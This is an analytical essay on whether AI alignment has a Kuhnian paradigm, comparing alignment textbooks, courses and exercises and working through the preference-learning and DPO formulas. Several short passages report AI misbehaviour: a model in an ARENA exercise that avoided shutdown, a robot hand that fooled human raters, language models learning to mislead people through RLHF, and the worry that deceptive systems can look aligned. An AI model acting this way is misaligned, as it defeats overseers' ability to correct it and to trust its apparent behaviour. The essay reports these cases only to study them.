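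The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Sharkey also thinks the current concepts are inadequate. He defines a paradigm as a set of concepts, methods and standards, which resembles Kuhn's wide sense. Borrowing such a set from neuroscience does not give a field a paradigm in the narrow sense of an achievement that serves as a model. Sharkey also concedes that if interpretability counts as part of machine learning, "pre-paradigmatic" may be a valid description of it.

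*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on another part of Kuhn's work, the shared values, such as accuracy and simplicity, by which scientists judge theories. It proposes rules that would let outsiders check whether alignment researchers follow these values, for instance by trying to reproduce and break each other's results. To these values it adds a margin of safety under the worst plausible assumptions. The paper also warns that the field's high stakes and incompatible frameworks can reward premature consensus. If that is right, agreement among alignment textbooks would be weaker evidence of a solved problem than agreement among physics textbooks.

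Kuhn's advice to identify a community first and then ask what it shares is hard to follow in AI alignment. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that many researchers would define AI safety as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, but in practice they treat some research on harms as marginal or as belonging to another field. *Mind the Gap!* finds a similar problem with "alignment", which safety and ethics researchers use in different senses.

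### Two general textbooks

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* online in 2024, and CRC Press published the print edition in 2025. According to the abstract, he wanted to consolidate fragmented knowledge, make the main ideas more precise and lower the barriers to entry. He draws on engineering, economics, biology and philosophy because he thinks AI safety is more than a machine learning problem.

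The *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), has nine chapters, each answering a question such as "Why is telling AI systems what we want so hard?" The draft chapter on strategies distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether an AI system pursues the objectives people want, from control, which restrains a system that acts against human interests. The chapter uses "safety" for the whole problem of harm from AI.

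| | Hendrycks | Grey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs | Misuse, misalignment, systemic risks |
| Competition between developers | A category of risk | A pressure that makes all the risks worse |
| Alignment | One section of a chapter on single AI systems | Mainly three chapters, on specifying goals, on how training generalizes and on oversight |
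| Interpretability | Part of a shorter treatment of monitoring | A chapter |
| What readers do | Answer review questions and, on the course, carry out a project | Learn to understand, evaluate and discuss |

Both books discuss misuse and the danger of systems that act against people's wishes, but they arrange the subject differently, so a reader would form different ideas of how large a part alignment plays in it. The *Atlas* team makes this comparison itself in *AI Safety Atlas*, a funding request on Manifund. The team exaggerates slightly when it says that Hendrycks treats alignment and robustness in one subsection, since the online contents of the Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* list a separate section for each.

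Neither book contains an agreed solution to the alignment problem. In the chapter on strategies, CeSIA writes that researchers disagree about what a solution would look like. It lists a few requirements that seem "relatively consensual", such as that a method should keep working as systems become more capable. CeSIA's *ASI Safety* adds that making a superintelligent system safe probably requires "a new paradigm".

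The alignment textbooks are meant to teach different things than a physics textbook is. Grey and colleagues say what readers should gain from each chapter, such as the ability to assess claims about AI progress or take part in policy discussions. They do not promise in any of the nine descriptions that readers will be able to solve a particular kind of problem. Hendrycks's online edition has a place for review questions with answers that readers can reveal, and the course on his book ends with four weeks of open projects. One student tested how well current AI models make long-term ethical decisions in simulated scenarios. A project like this can succeed or fail, but the student cannot check the result against an answer in a textbook.

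University groups teach in a similar way. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week summer course run by the MIT student group MAIA, is a reading group with no assigned work outside its weekly meetings. Its members discuss evidence and arguments about misalignment, which resembles the training Kuhn described for philosophers and social scientists more than the training he described for physicists.

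### Exercises with checkable answers

ARENA, a training course for people who want to do technical alignment research, comes much closer to Kuhn's picture. Students write code, and automatic tests check whether it behaves as it should. *New ARENA material*, a 2026 announcement, describes eight new sets of exercises, each taking a day or two.

In one set of ARENA exercises, students repeat an experiment on how language models represent truth. They feed a model true and false statements, record its internal activity, and train a simple classifier called a linear probe to separate the two groups. In another set, they write the code for an attribution graph, which traces how features inside a model affect one another and its answer. The exercises on reinforcement learning, which means training systems by reward, have students build standard methods themselves, including learning from human feedback.

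These are solved problems, but most of the solutions are very new. The exercises follow recent research papers step by step, much as Van Vleck took worked solutions from journals a year or two old. The tests can show whether a student has built the probe correctly, but not whether the probe has found what the model "believes". If Sharkey is right, specialists don't agree on what a feature is either. ARENA's students therefore share techniques more than answers to the field's main questions.

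Some of the exercises teach students to doubt such results. One asks them to explain why an attempt to steer a model by changing its internal activity failed. Another is about a model that took steps to avoid being shut down before it had finished its tasks. Students change the test environment to find out whether the model was misaligned or whether there is a more ordinary explanation, such as incompetence. In Kuhn's account, students learn to see resemblances between problems, but in these exercises they practice questioning a resemblance that looks obvious.

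The announcement also changes ARENA's advice on how to study. Its developers used to tell students to write the code without an AI assistant, because working through details by hand gave them a better understanding. They recommend in the announcement that more people use language models to move quickly and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. If Kuhn was right that the skill comes from working the problems, students who follow this advice will finish more of the course but gain less from each part. The announcement includes no test results for either way of studying.

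### Learning a reward from human preferences

The best candidate for an exemplar in alignment is a method that uses people's choices to learn what they want. For example, it is hard to write a formula that scores a simulated robot's backflips, but anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. CeSIA's *Learning from feedback* reports that a robot learned to backflip from about 900 such choices, while a scoring formula that someone spent two hours writing by hand gave a less elegant result.

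The method gives each attempt a number, called its reward, and assumes that people usually choose the attempt with the higher reward. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of attempts A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two attempts with equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

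A student can also work backward from choices to rewards. Suppose people choose A over B 73 times in 100, and B over C equally often. The reward gap in each pair is about 1, so A's reward is about 2 above C's, and the formula predicts that people will choose A over C 88 times in 100. If they choose C over A 73 times in 100 instead, their preferences go in a circle and no set of rewards can match them. The best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for each pair.

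In practice, a computer adjusts a neural network called the reward model, which assigns the rewards, to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A second stage trains the robot to earn a high reward. Chatbot developers use the same two stages for written answers and call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They usually also penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its starting version.

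In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model, which they called direct preference optimization. When the second stage has done its work perfectly, the chatbot's probability of giving an answer has changed by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. The change in probability therefore reveals the reward. If β is the strength of the penalty, they could write an answer's score as

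s(A) = β × ln(new probability of A / old probability of A)

This differs from the reward only by an amount that is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The formula for choices keeps its form:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Suppose β is 0.5, and training makes answer A 7.4 times as likely as before but leaves B unchanged. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, and multiplying it by β gives an s(A) of 1. Since s(B) is 0, the probability that people prefer A is again 0.73. Developers can therefore train the chatbot directly on people's choices.

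The formula for choices resembles Kuhn's main example, f = ma, though this comparison is the report's own. Both are law-sketches that take a different form in each application. In the backflip problem, r comes from a reward model, while in direct preference optimization it comes from a ratio of probabilities. In another version, an AI system makes the comparisons using written principles, and the same formula turns its choices into rewards. Chess ratings also use the formula, with a gap of about 174 points in place of a gap of 1 in r. Someone who has worked through the backflip example can learn to see the others as the same problem.

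The comparison breaks down over what counts as a right answer. If a physics student leaves a force out of f = ma, the pendulum will not move as predicted. The preference formula predicts only what people will choose, and they can be wrong. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. People preferred the trick, and the reward model learned their preferences correctly. A student who sets up such a problem has to decide who will make the choices and what they will see, and the formula doesn't help with either decision.

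### Whether the field counts this as a solution

Most alignment teaching presents preference learning as a useful technique with serious gaps. CeSIA's version of the chapter, last updated in December 2023, gives long lists of the technique's problems. Raters may be biased or unable to judge a difficult answer, and a reward model may give high scores to nonsense that it never saw in training. The chapter calls instruction tuning, the use of such methods to make a chatbot follow instructions, "very superficial" as a case of outer alignment, which means giving a system the right objective. It also expresses doubt that the technique helps with inner alignment, which means that the system actually adopts that objective. It describes inner alignment as the more central concern of safety researchers.

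In the MIT course, MAIA's *Week 2* likewise tells students that RLHF and reward modeling somewhat improve alignment but leave "important gaps". The main readings include OpenAI's account of training a model to follow instructions and a 2024 paper that found language models learning to mislead people through RLHF, so students meet the method and a case against it in the same week. The draft chapter in the *Atlas* goes further and says that researchers still debate whether RLHF does more good than harm, since it may make a deceptive system look aligned and therefore harder to detect.

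Books for engineers use "alignment" differently. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 312-page textbook on that method, has the subtitle "LLM alignment and post-training". Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. The publisher Manning says its *Evaluation and Alignment, The Seminal Papers* (2026) will help readers balance "helpfulness, safety, and brand voice". A model that speaks in the tone its owner prefers is aligned in this sense, regardless of how it would behave if nobody were checking.

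An autumn 2025 lecture at UC San Diego falls between the two. It lists RLHF, AI feedback, direct preference optimization and supervised fine-tuning as popular ways to train models to be aligned, and says they are "not just for safety" because they also improve reasoning and instruction following. Three of the four can use the formula for choices.

Engineers and safety researchers are much like Kuhn's chemist and physicist, who disagreed about whether a helium atom is a molecule because they had learned from different problems. An engineer may well say that a chatbot trained on human preferences is aligned, because people now prefer its replies. A researcher who worries about deception would want to know why the chatbot gives those replies.

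Preference learning works as an exemplar for people who do post-training. One could argue that it is also a first paradigm, since reward hacking and unreliable raters look like Kuhn's puzzles and engineers work on them within the method. But Kuhn's puzzle-solvers can assume that a solution exists. Researchers who fear that a capable system could deceive its raters cannot assume this, and collecting more choices from the same raters would not justify the assumption. In alignment more broadly, preference learning is therefore an accepted technique, but researchers dispute whether it solves the problem.

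### Kuhn's tests and the historians' tests

Hendrycks and the *Atlas* share many concerns, but they lack the kind of agreement Kuhn expected of rival textbooks in a mature science. They divide up the subject differently, and their courses are not built around a common set of solved problems. ARENA and Lambert's book do teach solved problems, but these come mostly from machine learning, which has used reinforcement learning and classifiers for decades. The strongest agreement is therefore about methods that alignment researchers borrowed from a neighboring field.

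*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues with rival schools, as Kuhn expected of books in a field without a paradigm, though it is written for general readers. Its online notes include *Resources for Chapter 11*, which responds to other people's proposals and reasons for optimism. That chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", judges how ready AI companies are to align a superintelligent system. The textbooks are calmer in tone. Grey and colleagues present rival strategies side by side and recommend combining several, because one alone may not be enough. Kuhn did not describe this way of writing about an unsettled field.

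The historians' questions are easier to answer. Textbook authors do reorganize the field. CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS* says the project turns "scattered AI Safety research into clear, systematic knowledge", which is almost how Fleck describes the handbook. As with Fleck's mosaic, the authors' plan involves choices that no single paper settles, such as whether to treat an arms race between companies as a risk in itself or as a cause of other risks.

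They also promote programs, as Sommerfeld did with his theory of spectra. Hendrycks opens his book with catastrophic risks, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, endorsing the print edition, treats it as an argument that readers may dispute. Grey and colleagues end by inviting readers to join the people working on AI safety. In their funding request, they write more directly that the *Atlas* can make policymakers and the public take AI risks more seriously. ARENA's slant is less obvious. Its new chapter is named after the alignment science blog of Anthropic, an AI company, and three of the chapter's five exercise sets draw directly on that blog, so students practice on problems that one company's researchers thought worth solving.

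The audience matters too. Grey and colleagues collect reader ratings for every chapter, which average 4.2 out of 5 for newer chapters and 3.7 for older ones. Students asked for more diagrams and more connections between ideas, and the authors planned revisions in response. Kuhn's account allows such changes in teaching, and nothing in the request suggests that readers changed what the authors say about AI. Publishers' audiences may have a larger effect, since a book for companies that sell chatbots can count brand voice as part of alignment.

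The historians' description of textbook authors therefore fits alignment well. Their stronger claim, that textbooks change the research that follows, is harder to test so soon. More than 400 students had used the *Atlas* by early 2025, according to the funding request, but we can't tell from this figure which problems they later chose to work on. Once ARENA's graduates have had time to publish, historians could trace them through their papers, as Kaiser did with the users of Feynman diagrams.
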